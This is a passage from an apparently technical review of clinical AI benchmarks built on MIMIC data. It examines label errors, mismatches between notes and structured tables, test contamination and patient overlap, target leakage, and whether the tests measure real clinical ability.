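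The same group later published a harder version in *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It appears to use the same 105 notes but includes statements that need interpretation. An annotator checking "fever settled after antibiotics" (an invented example) would have to compare a series of temperatures with the dose times. The table shows how many facts were inconsistent in each version.

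| Type of note | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 727 of 1,908 (38%) | 1,456 of 3,497 (42%) |
| Physician notes | 300 of 1,530 (20%) | 453 of 2,841 (16%) |
| Nursing notes | 141 of 663 (21%) | 286 of 1,704 (17%) |
| All notes | 1,168 of 4,101 (28%) | 2,195 of 8,042 (27%) |

Discharge summaries, which most MIMIC question sets use, had the highest rate of disagreement in both versions. Clinicians write them in hindsight, so they have more chances to misremember a date or copy an outdated drug list.

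Many of the disagreements between notes and tables are harmless for most questions. In the 2024 version, 56% of them concerned time, and in 58% of those the note and the table were exactly one hour apart. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the hospital's software caused these one-hour differences, which make up about a third of all disagreements. Without them, the overall rate would be roughly 19% instead of 28%. They matter if a question asks when a nurse took a blood sample, but not if it asks for the result.

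De-identification may also have created some mismatches that weren't in the hospital's own records. The group chose MIMIC-III partly because MIMIC-IV's notes have no dates to check.

MIMIC-IV allows comparisons that don't need dates, and agreement between records varies widely by subject. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* compared the discharge summary's list of drugs taken before admission with the list made by emergency staff. About 74% of the drugs in the summaries also appeared in the emergency list when matched by active ingredient. The discharge destination matched in 97% of cases, and the patient's sex in 99.96%. The team read the 122 records where the sex differed, and most concerned transgender patients or others whose notes discussed gender identity, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that one of the records is wrong.

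As with DrugEHRQA, a model that copies the note correctly can be marked wrong on a question whose answer came from the table. Developers can avoid this by dropping questions on which the two sources conflict or by accepting both answers.

### Reference texts that contain facts the model can't know

Some tests have a model write part of a discharge summary and compare the result with what the hospital's staff wrote. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (2024) describes one such competition, Discharge Me!, which drew 211 submissions from 16 teams. The competition's data cover 109,168 MIMIC-IV admissions through the emergency department.

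The organisers removed two sections from each discharge summary and had teams generate them with their systems. The "Brief Hospital Course" describes the stay for other clinicians, and the "Discharge Instructions" explain the stay and the next steps to the patient. Teams could use the rest of the summary, radiology reports, the patient's main complaint and the emergency department's diagnosis codes, and could add other MIMIC-IV data. The organisers later acknowledged that the diagnosis codes might not be final and planned to remove them.

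The sections that systems had to write can contain facts missing from the material the systems were given. For example, the entry described in *e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024* (2024) wrote the hospital course mainly from the sections before it, which cover matters such as the patient's history and test results. The doctor who wrote the original hospital course had treated the patient or worked with people who had.

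Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, measured how common such facts are. They compared 100 sets of discharge instructions that doctors had written for MIMIC-IV patients with the patients' hospital courses. Two senior medical students independently marked every fact about the patient that was wrong or that the hospital course didn't support, then agreed on a final version. General advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, didn't count. They found 286 unsupported or wrong facts, almost three per patient.

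Most of the unsupported facts weren't mistakes by the doctors. A fact could have come from another section of the note or from a conversation that nobody wrote down, or the plan could have changed just before the patient left. The study's design probably also increased the count. To make the work manageable, the team chose patients with a short hospital course and fairly long instructions, which leaves more of the instructions without support. A test that gives the model the whole record should have fewer unsupported facts, but still some.

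An invented example shows how this affects scores. Suppose the doctor wrote:

> We found a clot in your leg and started a blood thinner. See your heart doctor in two weeks.

The models' input doesn't mention the appointment. One model writes only the first sentence, which is all the input supports. All 12 of its words appear among the reference's 19, so its precision is 1, its recall is 12/19 and its F1 is 0.77. Another model writes the same sentence and adds a guess, "See your kidney doctor in four weeks." The specialist and the date are both wrong, but 17 of its 19 words match, so its F1 is higher, at 0.89, even though the first answer would be better for the patient.

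Models trained on reference texts that contain unsupported facts also learn to produce them. Hegselmann and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the 100 original sets of instructions, and its summaries averaged 2.6 unsupported or wrong facts each. After they removed or replaced such facts in the training examples, the average fell to 1.55, and the model left out no more of the important information than before. GPT-4, given no examples, averaged 0.45. They also found that common automatic scores were a poor measure of a summary's faithfulness.

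Comparing the model's text with its source material rather than the doctor's version would avoid penalising cautious answers. MeDiSumQA instead drops questions that the remaining text can't answer.

### Labels drafted by models

A language model can draft a label from a patient's chart where the hospital recorded none, but it makes errors. In EHR-DS-QA, a physician found about 5.5% of a sample of model-written answers wrong. The error rate can be much higher when a label requires several steps.

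MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from a description of the case. Its cases come from reports in medical journals, not from MIMIC, but its labelling method would work equally well on MIMIC notes. GPT-3.5 matched cases with suitable calculators, GPT-4 extracted the necessary facts and a program applied the formula.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test questions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro calculate each score five times without access to the original label, and generally kept a new label only if at least four results agreed. This produced labels for 887 questions. The new label differed from the old one by more than 5% in 220 cases, and Gemini classed the score as impossible to calculate from the case in another 66. Together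 these make up 27% of the test. A separate check, in which Gemini reviewed the original calculations, flagged nearly the same share.

The mistakes they found had several causes:

- GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein, and extracted a value that no living patient could have.
- A program counted one item twice when calculating a score for consciousness.
- One question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

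Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the disputed questions themselves. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the original in 10. Ye and colleagues describe 27% as a minimum, but this result suggests a somewhat lower figure. If the 50 questions are typical of all 286 disputed ones, about 80% of the disputed questions' original labels are wrong, or 22% of the labels in the whole test. Errors among the 160 questions on which Gemini couldn't settle on an answer would raise this estimate.

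The errors made good models look worse. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions when their answers were marked against the original labels. The same answers scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected labels. Part of that gain could come from mistakes that the tested models share with Gemini, since physicians confirmed only a small fraction of the new labels. The 887 questions also exclude those that were hardest for Gemini to resolve.

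Some questions have no single right answer. To compare opioids, doctors convert each dose into an equivalent dose of morphine. For someone taking 70 mg of methadone a day, older US guidance multiplies by 12, which gives 840 mg, while current guidance multiplies by 4.7, which gives 329 mg. Other cases describe an illness lasting weeks without specifying which day's score the model should calculate. Many MIMIC discharge summaries have the same problem, because a patient's test results change during the stay.

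### How two recent datasets checked their labels

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* used language models to turn sections of 300,720 discharge summaries into tables, which others can use as labels. Three doctors compared a sample of the tables with the original text. They reviewed 171 patients for each of ten sections, and two doctors independently reviewed 50 of those patients. The three doctors made 13,744 judgements in total.

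Accuracy ranged from 92.2% for test results to 99.8% for allergies. Omissions were the most common error, with 231 cases, while only 14 cases involved invented information. Agreement between the doctors was at least 88% in every section, measured with Gwet's AC1, which adjusts for chance and remains reliable when nearly all the judgements are the same.

Those figures describe single items, and a patient usually has many. In the section on past illnesses, 95% of items were correct, but only 73% of patients had a completely correct list. Two doctors reviewing the same patient's list reached the same verdict on every item only 56% of the time. A benchmark that asks for a patient's complete medical history would therefore have many more faulty answers than the accuracy of single items suggests.

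The accuracy figures also leave out items that the doctors called ambiguous. These made up 7% of all judgements but 24% of those on discharge medication. Counting them all as errors would lower the accuracy for discharge medication from 97% to about 74%. That figure would be too low, because one doctor routinely chose "ambiguous" when the note didn't give a drug's strength, while the others approved the same kind of item. Still, developers who need exact doses often can't get them from the notes.

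The doctors checked only whether the tables match the notes. If a discharge summary gives the wrong dose, a perfect extraction will contain the wrong dose too.

In *MedicalBench*, Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026) tested whether discharge summaries support the billing codes assigned to them. They looked for codes that a hospital coder had assigned but that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o3, classified as unrelated to the note. This produces difficult questions, but it also collects the coders' mistakes, because a code that both models classify as unrelated may be wrong. The team therefore couldn't rely on the codes as labels, so two annotators with medical training reviewed each pair of note and condition. If they judged the condition related, they marked the sentences that supported it. A specialist then checked the result.

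The final set has 823 pairs, 352 supported and 471 unsupported. The unsupported pairs include conditions that the team added to mislead models, so these totals don't show how many billing codes lacked support. The paper is also unclear about how the team handled disagreements between the two annotators. One passage describes keeping only the pairs on which both agreed, while another describes a review that settled the differences. If the team dropped disputed pairs, the labels are more reliable but the test contains fewer of the unclear cases that doctors face.

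In one published example, a patient takes calcium acetate, valganciclovir and furosemide, and the excerpt doesn't mention the kidneys. GPT-5 answered that kidney failure was unrelated to the note. The experts disagreed, because doctors often give this combination to people with severe kidney disease. Their reasoning is medically sound, but coding rules forbid this kind of inference, so a model trained to follow those rules would lose marks here.

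The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had an F1 of 0.62, barely above the 0.60 that a program would get by answering "related" every time (precision 352/823, recall 1). However, F1 ignores correct rejections, so it does not reflect everything the models can do. GPT-5 had an F1 of only 0.56 but answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for that program.

### How to make the labels more reliable

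Two clinicians can label the same items independently, without seeing the existing label. The developers should report how often the clinicians agreed before discussing their differences, because discussion raises agreement. In the 2026 comparison of notes and tables, two annotators labelled every note and an independent reviewer then checked all 105 notes. Kwon and colleagues report agreement of 0.888 on whether a fact was consistent.

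Few teams can afford this for thousands of items, but they can check a random sample. If clinicians find 10 errors in 200 randomly chosen labels, the overall error rate is probably between 3% and 9%. Reviewing the items where strong models' answers differ from the key will find more errors per hour, as it did for MedCalc-Bench, but it can't give the overall error rate. A team with limited money could split its budget between the two methods.

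Annotators should also write down their reasons. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) tested models on CLIP, a set of MIMIC-III discharge summaries in which experts marked every action needed after the patient leaves the hospital. Many of the models' apparent errors came from the annotators' conventions. For example, the annotators counted a line recording that a patient went home with services as a follow-up appointment. Dalmia and colleagues argue that without the annotators' reasons, nobody can tell whether a model misunderstood the patient's care or only failed to guess the convention.

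When developers find errors, they should publish the corrections under a new version number. Searle and colleagues released a version of the MIMIC-III codes that marks which codes their method confirmed and which it added.

MedCalc-Bench's developers began releasing corrected versions in November 2025, but Anthropic probably used the original labels for the scores it published in January 2026, according to an attempt by Ye and colleagues to reproduce the results. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state which version of the answer key they used.

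## Could a model have seen the answers already?

Developers have trained some clinical models on MIMIC notes and then tested them on questions built from the same notes. For leading general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, nobody outside the companies has established whether the training data includes MIMIC text. A test can also reveal its answers to a model that was not trained on MIMIC. Researchers use "leakage" for three separate problems, and a check for one won't find the others.

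| Problem | Invented example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: test material, or its source notes, is in a model's training data | Someone posts a question set on a public website, and a company collects the page for training | Show the model half of a test item and see whether it can continue the text word for word |
| Patient overlap: the same patient is in the training and test data, or in two datasets treated as separate | A developer trains a model on a woman's 2010 stay in MIMIC-III and tests it on the same stay in MIMIC-IV | Compare patient numbers, if the datasets share them |
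| Target leakage: the input already states or encodes the answer and would not be available at the time of the real decision | A model "predicts" on a patient's first day whether the patient will die, using a list of codes that includes brain death | Find out when each input became available to hospital staff |

### Models trained on MIMIC notes

Developers often train clinical language models on text from MIMIC. Bio_ClinicalBERT, a small model from 2019, was trained on MIMIC-III's notes. GatorTron's developers at the University of Florida added MIMIC-III to a much larger collection of their own hospital's notes, and Me-LLaMA's developers used notes from both databases. All three teams then tested their models on MedNLI, a test of whether a statement follows from a sentence in a MIMIC-III note.

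Li and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 113,814 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV and tested it on 6,975 visits by other patients. Its F1 was 0.51 for diagnoses that the early record supports, compared with 0.40 for the best model without this training. The 0.51 is a fair estimate of how the trained model would do on new patients at the same hospital. The comparison with GPT-5.5 or Claude is less fair, because the trained model had learned how this hospital's staff record diagnoses.

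Li and colleagues tried to measure how much that familiarity helped. A program that copied the diagnoses of the most similar training visit had an F1 of 0.13. But when they gave the trained model only the patient's demographic details and main complaint, it still scored 0.34, about the same as one leading model did with the full record. The trained model clearly used the medical evidence, but much of its score didn't depend on that evidence.

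*BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical text tasks, describes a check for memorised test items. The researchers gave each model part of an item and asked five times for the next five tokens. They flagged the item if the model reproduced the text exactly in at least three attempts. They flagged few items on most clinical tasks, but a higher proportion for Me-LLaMA's largest version on a 2018 n2c2 collection about drugs and their side effects. Those notes are MIMIC-III discharge summaries, so the result fits what Me-LLaMA's developers report about its training.

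### What is known about general models

Companies rarely publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of that data in a model's output. Li and colleagues cut radiology reports from MIMIC in half and asked three models to continue them. Radiologists use many stock phrases, so the team compared each continuation with the real second half and with a random report from the same database.

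| Model | Exact ten-token matches with the real text | Exact ten-token matches with a random report | Longest match with the real text, average in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-550B | 0% | 0% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2% | 0% | 4.2 |

The longest match for any model was twelve tokens, which could be a stock phrase. The samples for GPT-5.5 and Claude were small. Li and colleagues conclude that the results don't show memorisation but can't rule out earlier exposure to MIMIC. A model can also learn from a text without being able to recite it, and this kind of test wouldn't detect that.

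Models without special training found only 3% to 31% of the diagnoses that the early record doesn't state. A model that had memorised the patients should be able to name these diagnoses, so widespread memorisation of the answers is unlikely. This is weaker evidence that models haven't memorised the notes, because a model could have memorised radiology reports without having seen the separate table of diagnoses.

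PhysioNet's access controls make it harder for test material to reach the web, but some is there anyway. On Hugging Face, anyone can download a MIMIC-IV question set from *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), along with its reference answers and several models' predictions. Only the notes require credentialed access. A company that collects text from the site could therefore pick up the answers without obtaining MIMIC.

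In a reading test such as EHRNoteQA, the model receives the notes with the question, so having seen the notes before should help only a little, but having seen the answers could help a lot. In a test such as Discharge Me!, where systems write a missing section of a discharge summary, the answer is in the original note, so a model that had memorised the note could copy out the section.

Leaked answers may raise a high score only slightly. If a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and would get a share *k* of the others right, its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*k*. A model that would normally get 92% on EHRNoteQA but has memorised a fifth of the answers would have an expected score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.92, or 93.6%. A gain of 1.6 points wouldn't look suspicious, but it could move the model up several places because the best models' scores are close together.

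### Do models do worse on new cases?

Researchers can also look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on cases from before and after its training cut-off, the date when its training data end. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities and tested 38 models. Of these, 32 (84%) scored lower on cases published after their cut-off than on the full set. The differences were fairly small, and the largest drop was 3.99%.

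Either memorised cases or outdated medical knowledge would produce this pattern, and the researchers think both contributed. When they let six models look up medical references while answering cases from January 2026, all six improved. Qwen3-14B rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, matching its score on the full set without references. This suggests that missing knowledge explains a good part of the drop, although the references might have improved its answers to older cases too.

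None of these cases come from MIMIC, so the 84% shows a risk for medical tests in general and isn't an estimate for MIMIC. Nobody can yet run the same comparison on MIMIC's discharge summaries, because the most recent ones date from about 2019, before any leading model's training cut-off.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and judged that 49 (88%) did not address contamination. They relied on public documents, so a team that checked for contamination without reporting it would count among the 49. They suggest adding a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that marks a file as test material. Companies that train models can search for the string and exclude the file. This depends on the companies' cooperation, and it doesn't work if someone copies the questions without the string.

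### When the same patient appears twice

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV contain the same admissions from 2008 to 2012. A developer who trains a model on one database and tests it on the other may therefore test it on some of the hospital stays it was trained on. Bio_ClinicalBERT, for example, may have been trained on the notes of some patients who appear in MIMIC-IV tests. Patient IDs and dates differ between the two databases, so developers can't use them to find the duplicates.

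*MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2022) offers a way around this problem. It includes only MIMIC-III stays recorded in CareVue, the system the hospital's intensive care units used until they switched to MetaVision in 2008. Some of those patients returned to the hospital later and so were also in MIMIC-IV. The researchers could match patients across the two databases, and they removed the 6,636 who appeared in both.

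The subset contains too many deaths, because only patients who survived an earlier stay could return later and be dropped. It may also overlap with the current MIMIC-IV tables, because the researchers compared it with version 2.0, before the laboratory added stays from 2020 to 2022. Someone treated in 2005 and not again until 2021 could be in both. Any overlap matters less for tests built on discharge summaries, which don't cover those later years.

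Overlap can also occur within a single database, because many patients have several stays. Suppose a developer randomly puts 80% of all discharge summaries in the training set and the rest in the test set. If a patient has *n* summaries and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one other is in the training set is about 1 − 0.2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 80% for a patient with two summaries and 96% for a patient with three. Clinicians often copy text from earlier notes, so the model may have learned part of the test note almost word for word.

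The remedy is to keep all of a patient's records in the same set. Li and colleagues did this, as did *THCM-CAL* (2025), a risk-prediction study that used both databases.

#### How many patients do EHRNoteQA and EHR-DS-QA share?

Splitting by patient doesn't help if the training and test questions come from separate projects that both drew on MIMIC-IV. A developer might train a model on EHR-DS-QA, which covers 14,967 patients, and test it on EHRNoteQA, which has one question for each of 962 patients. Nobody seems to have published a count of the patients who appear in both datasets, but it can be roughly estimated.

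MIMIC-IV's patient numbers are random, so we can treat the two projects' patients as independent random samples from the same pool of *N* patients. The expected overlap is then 962 × 14,967/*N* patients.

- If the pool is everyone with a discharge summary, *N* is 145,915 and the expected overlap is about 99 patients.
- Both projects left out long records. If the pool is only the 70% or so of patients whose notes were short enough for EHRNoteQA, *N* is about 102,000 and the expected overlap is about 141.

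Roughly 100 to 140 of EHRNoteQA's patients, or 10% to 15%, may also be in EHR-DS-QA. Chance alone could move either end of that range by about 20 patients. The projects' selection rules could also shift the overlap in either direction. EHRNoteQA has an unusually large share of patients with two or three summaries, who had more chances to enter EHR-DS-QA. But EHR-DS-QA has few long summaries, so it is less likely to include many of EHRNoteQA's Level 2 patients.

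A credentialed user can replace this estimate with an exact count, because Kotschenreuther lists the MIMIC-IV patient, admission and note numbers for every summary in EHR-DS-QA. The user would count the distinct patient numbers that appear in both datasets. EHR-DS-QA stores its numbers as text, so the user should first convert both lists to the same format, or a program may wrongly report no matches. Comparing the note numbers would then show whether the two datasets share summaries or only patients.

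The developer should remove the shared patients from the training data before training. Comparing a finished model's scores on shared and unshared patients is a weaker check. With 100 shared patients and a score of about 90%, the margin of error is 6 points either way, which could easily hide a real advantage.

### Inputs that give away the answer

Target leakage occurs when a model's input reveals the outcome it is supposed to predict, even if the model has never been exposed to the test. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors find appendicitis, and the patient goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, staff know only about the pain. The hospital's final diagnosis codes include everything that followed, so a model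 that uses them to predict the death has information that wasn't available on the first day.

Ramadan and colleagues trained three simple models to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions, of which 2% ended in death. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On this scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the three models scored between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than published models that used much more of the record.

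Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the codes most strongly linked to death. Less obvious codes also helped predict it. One model used a code for a minor eye injury, perhaps because staff have time to record small problems only when a patient is stable.

Ramadan and colleagues also measured how common the mistake is. They reviewed 100 frequently cited studies that built prediction models, 50 on each database. Ninety-two predicted something that happened during the same hospital stay, and 37 of those (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs, which the documentation for both databases warns against. The review doesn't show how much this inflated each study's results, and some codes, such as those for diabetes, describe conditions doctors would have known about from the start. But MIMIC doesn't record when each code was added, so researchers can't tell which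 codes were added early in the stay.

Hospitals also mark whether a condition was present on admission, but this doesn't solve the problem because coders add the mark after they assign the codes, so it too depends on hindsight. Ramadan and colleagues recommend choosing the moment of prediction first, then using only information already stored in the record by then. Diagnosis codes from earlier admissions may be suitable.

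Other inputs can also leak the outcome. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) corrects its authors' earlier work on predicting deaths in intensive care. Their model was supposed to make its prediction after 48 hours, but one of its inputs was the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. They removed that input and replaced all their earlier results.

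A model can be given a correctly dated test result before staff could have read it. MIMIC-IV often records both when an event happened and when staff could read the result. Li and colleagues found that the gap was typically 1.2 hours for laboratory results and 1.8 hours for radiology reports. Their main test used the earlier time. When they used the later one, 19% of the radiology reports dropped out of the input, and the F1 of their trained model fell from 0.546 to 0.512.

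#### Discharge summaries in tests of diagnosis

Discharge summaries can also expose language models to the answers. This is intended in EHRNoteQA, which tests whether a model can find the answer in the notes. In a test of diagnosis, however, the model should know only what a doctor would know when the patient arrives. Developers often build such cases from discharge summaries and remove the name of the disease, but the remaining text can still include information learned later.

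*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* measures how well this works. The researchers gave four open-weight models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked the models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Record from arrival, with the patient's earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Case summary written by a language model, as in existing tests | 39.7% |
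| History taken from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The case summaries had already passed a filter meant to reject any that gave away the diagnosis. Deleting the names of diagnoses from all the texts lowered every score by 3 to 5 points but left the gaps between the scores unchanged. Other words that pointed to the answer still remained. For example, "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding) suggests a bleed in the gut. The gaps also appeared in a second group of 1,091 patients, where they were 11 points for the case summaries and 18 for the discharge histories.

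Hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole difference. MIMIC-IV has no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the arrival record may leave out things the doctor knew. For example, a patient with black stools may well have mentioned them on arrival. The researchers therefore treat the differences as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. They also found that the fuller texts raised the scores of six interactive agents without changing their ranking much. A test with this flaw may therefore still show which model is better, even if it exaggerates how good they all are.

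### The patients withheld from MIMIC-IV

A set of patients whom outsiders have never seen would help with both contamination and patient overlap. On 16 November 2022, Johnson and colleagues on the MIMIC team set out to create one by removing 15,748 patients, about 5% of the total, from version 2.1 of MIMIC-IV. These patients had 23,093 hospital admissions and 3,762 intensive care stays. The team said it would keep them internally as a test set and leave them out of future releases.

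Two months later, in version 2.2, Johnson and colleagues withheld the same number of patients but changed which ones. Some patients in the new test set had been in the public data until then, and version 2.0, from June 2022, contained all the patients in that set. Anyone who downloaded an earlier version may still have these patients' tables. Some of the patients who were in intensive care between 2008 and 2012 are probably in MIMIC-III too, along with their notes.

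The withheld patients could still be a useful test for a model whose developers used only version 2.2 or later and never used MIMIC-III. The MIMIC team could run the model and publish only the score. But the release notes don't mention any use of these patients as a test set, and there seem to be no published results based on them.

Two members of the MIMIC team have helped to organise a competition with a smaller hidden test. Competing systems link phrases in discharge summaries to a standard list of medical terms (Hardman, Banks and colleagues, 2026, *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge*). The hidden test has 20 notes, and the organisers don't say whether these come from the withheld patients. An earlier round had about 70 hidden notes, according to *SNOBERT* (2024), one of the systems built for it. The organisers added those notes and their answers to the downloadable dataset after the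 competition ended, so developers can now train on them.

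## Do these tests measure clinical ability?

Most MIMIC benchmarks measure how well a model finds and combines facts that hospital staff have already written down. Doctors do a lot of this, but they also must decide what to ask, which tests to order and what to do before the results arrive. In a few newer benchmarks, the model has to request examinations and tests itself. Recent models do well on these, though under easier conditions than a doctor faces.

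### What makes a test valid

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or depression directly, so they have developed methods for checking whether a test measures them. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that "medical knowledge" and "diagnostic reasoning" in a language model pose the same problem, and they borrow the psychologists' methods.

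A test has content validity if it samples the whole of an ability, not just the parts that are easy to ask about. For example, a 1982 review of the Beck Depression Inventory, a common questionnaire, found that it covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well and two partly, but left out agitation.

Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores agree with an outside measure of the same ability. For the questionnaire, the outside measure could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis.

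Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Scores should agree with other measures of that ability and shouldn't correlate with measures of unrelated abilities. If a test of diagnosis ranks models in the same order as a test of spelling, it may be measuring something more general than diagnosis. Many psychologists now treat content and criterion validity as evidence for construct validity. They also assess the validity of a particular interpretation of the scores rather than of the test itself, so the same test can support one claim and not another.

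Researchers have spent decades studying how medical licensing exams relate to doctors' later performance, but their findings may not hold for language models. Even so, Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on public tests built from exams, while the other 40% used hospital data.

### The MedQA experiment

Alaa and colleagues tested these ideas on MedQA, a multiple-choice test built from US licensing exam questions. They matched each question to ten real patients at a large academic medical centre. If the correct answer was a drug or diagnosis, they looked for doctors' notes that gave it in the "Assessment and Plan" section. Seven models then answered the exam questions and the matching real cases, which came without answer options.

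Their main measure, α, is the probability that a model gets a real case right, given that it answered the matching exam question correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 exam questions correctly, and those 60 questions have 600 matching cases. If the model gets 300 of those cases right, α is 0.5.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases after a right exam answer (α) | Real cases after a wrong exam answer |
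|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Every model did worse on the real cases, and GPT-4 fell the most, from 0.71 to 0.28. α was only a little higher than each model's overall accuracy on real cases, so Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer on the exam doesn't strongly predict a right answer about a patient.

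That comparison understates how informative the exam was, because overall accuracy includes the cases that follow a right exam answer. It is clearer to compare them with the cases that follow a wrong one. The last column of the table, which isn't in the paper, estimates accuracy on those cases from the other three columns. If *m* is a model's MedQA score and β is its accuracy after a wrong exam answer, its overall accuracy on real cases is *m*α + (1 − *m*)β. For JSL MedLlama, 0.37 = 0.61 × 0.49 + 0.39β, so β is 0.18.

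On average, the models got 45% of real cases right when they had answered the corresponding exam question correctly, and 23% when they had not. Exam answers therefore helped predict which cases a model would get right, although part of the difference may arise because some diseases are easier to recognise in any format. For GPT-4, exam answers had almost no predictive value (29% against 26%).

GPT-4's result is also the hardest to interpret, because the model often gave no answer on the real notes and the published score doesn't separate missing answers from wrong ones. If it had left 40% of the cases unanswered, for example, a score of 0.28 would mean that it got 47% of the rest right, about the same as Llama 3.

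The experiment shows how to check a test against real cases, but other weaknesses make its figures rough. The real cases had messier notes than the exam questions and no answer options. All the models' scores fell as the researchers added more options to the exam questions, so the format probably explains some of the drop on the real cases. Two patients who take the same drug may also have little else in common, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may not be the best measure of similarity. GPT-4's exam score of 0.71 is also well below the 90.2% that other researchers have reported for it on MedQA.

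### What questions about a discharge summary test

In an invented example of a typical MIMIC question, a discharge summary reads "Apixaban held for GI bleed, restarted on day 4", and the model must say why the doctors stopped the apixaban. It has to find the line and know that "held" means stopped for a while and "GI bleed" means bleeding in the gut. The doctor who treated this patient had a harder job. When the patient arrived with black stools, the doctor had to suspect a bleed, order a blood count, weigh the danger of bleeding against the danger of a clot, and decide when to restart the drug. All those decisions were made before anyone wrote the summary.

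Answering such questions resembles the work of a billing coder, a researcher reviewing old charts, or a doctor taking over a colleague's patient or writing a referral letter. It has little in common with taking a history, examining a patient, choosing a treatment or noticing that the chart is wrong. A test like EHRNoteQA therefore has reasonable content validity as a test of chart reading but poor validity as a test of medical practice.

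The evidence for criterion validity has the same limit, because the clinicians in the EHRNoteQA study also marked answers about discharge summaries. A more demanding study would give the model to doctors and measure whether they found facts faster or made fewer mistakes.

Narrow scoring is common across medical benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that 19 of the 56 they reviewed (34%) measured only one thing, such as accuracy, and that 25 (45%) didn't build safety or fairness into their design. Under accuracy alone, a model that gets one drug dose dangerously wrong can score the same as one that misses a harmless detail.

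### A test in which the model orders the investigations

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built a test closer to the doctor's side of that example. They took 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis (957 patients), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder; 648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis (inflamed small pouches in the bowel wall; 257).

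The model first receives only the history of the patient's illness. It can then request a physical examination, a laboratory test or a scan, and a program returns the recorded result. For a hypothetical patient with pain under the right ribs, a model might request the examination, then liver tests, then an ultrasound. When it has enough information, it gives a diagnosis, without a list to choose from, and a treatment plan.

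The researchers took several steps to keep the diagnosis out of the input. They dropped patients whose history already named the disease, most of whom had come from another hospital with a diagnosis. They kept only the "findings" section of each scan report because the conclusions often named the disease. They also replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with underscores and included only the first result when staff had repeated a blood test.

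#### The 2024 results

Hager and colleagues tested Llama 2 and models built from it. They read the data use agreement as ruling out models they couldn't download, so they didn't test GPT-4.

They also compared the models with four doctors on an easier version of the test that supplied all the information at once. The doctors diagnosed 80 patients, 20 with each condition, mixed with 20 patients who had other problems, such as a hernia, so that the doctors wouldn't notice that the test covered only four conditions. Three doctors in training in Germany averaged 87.5%, and a senior doctor in the United States got 92.5%. The models scored 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors on average.

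The models did even worse when they had to request the information. The table gives the average accuracy across the four conditions for all 2,400 patients.

| Model | All information supplied (%) | Model requests information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 67.8 | 54.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8 | 45.5 |

No doctor took the version in which the model requests information, so the study doesn't show how much doctors' accuracy would have fallen.

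Other results help explain the low scores. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients, though the guidelines for all four conditions recommend one. The models also often misinterpreted test results. Given a value and its normal range, OASST correctly classified 70% of the low values and Llama 2 Chat only 27%.

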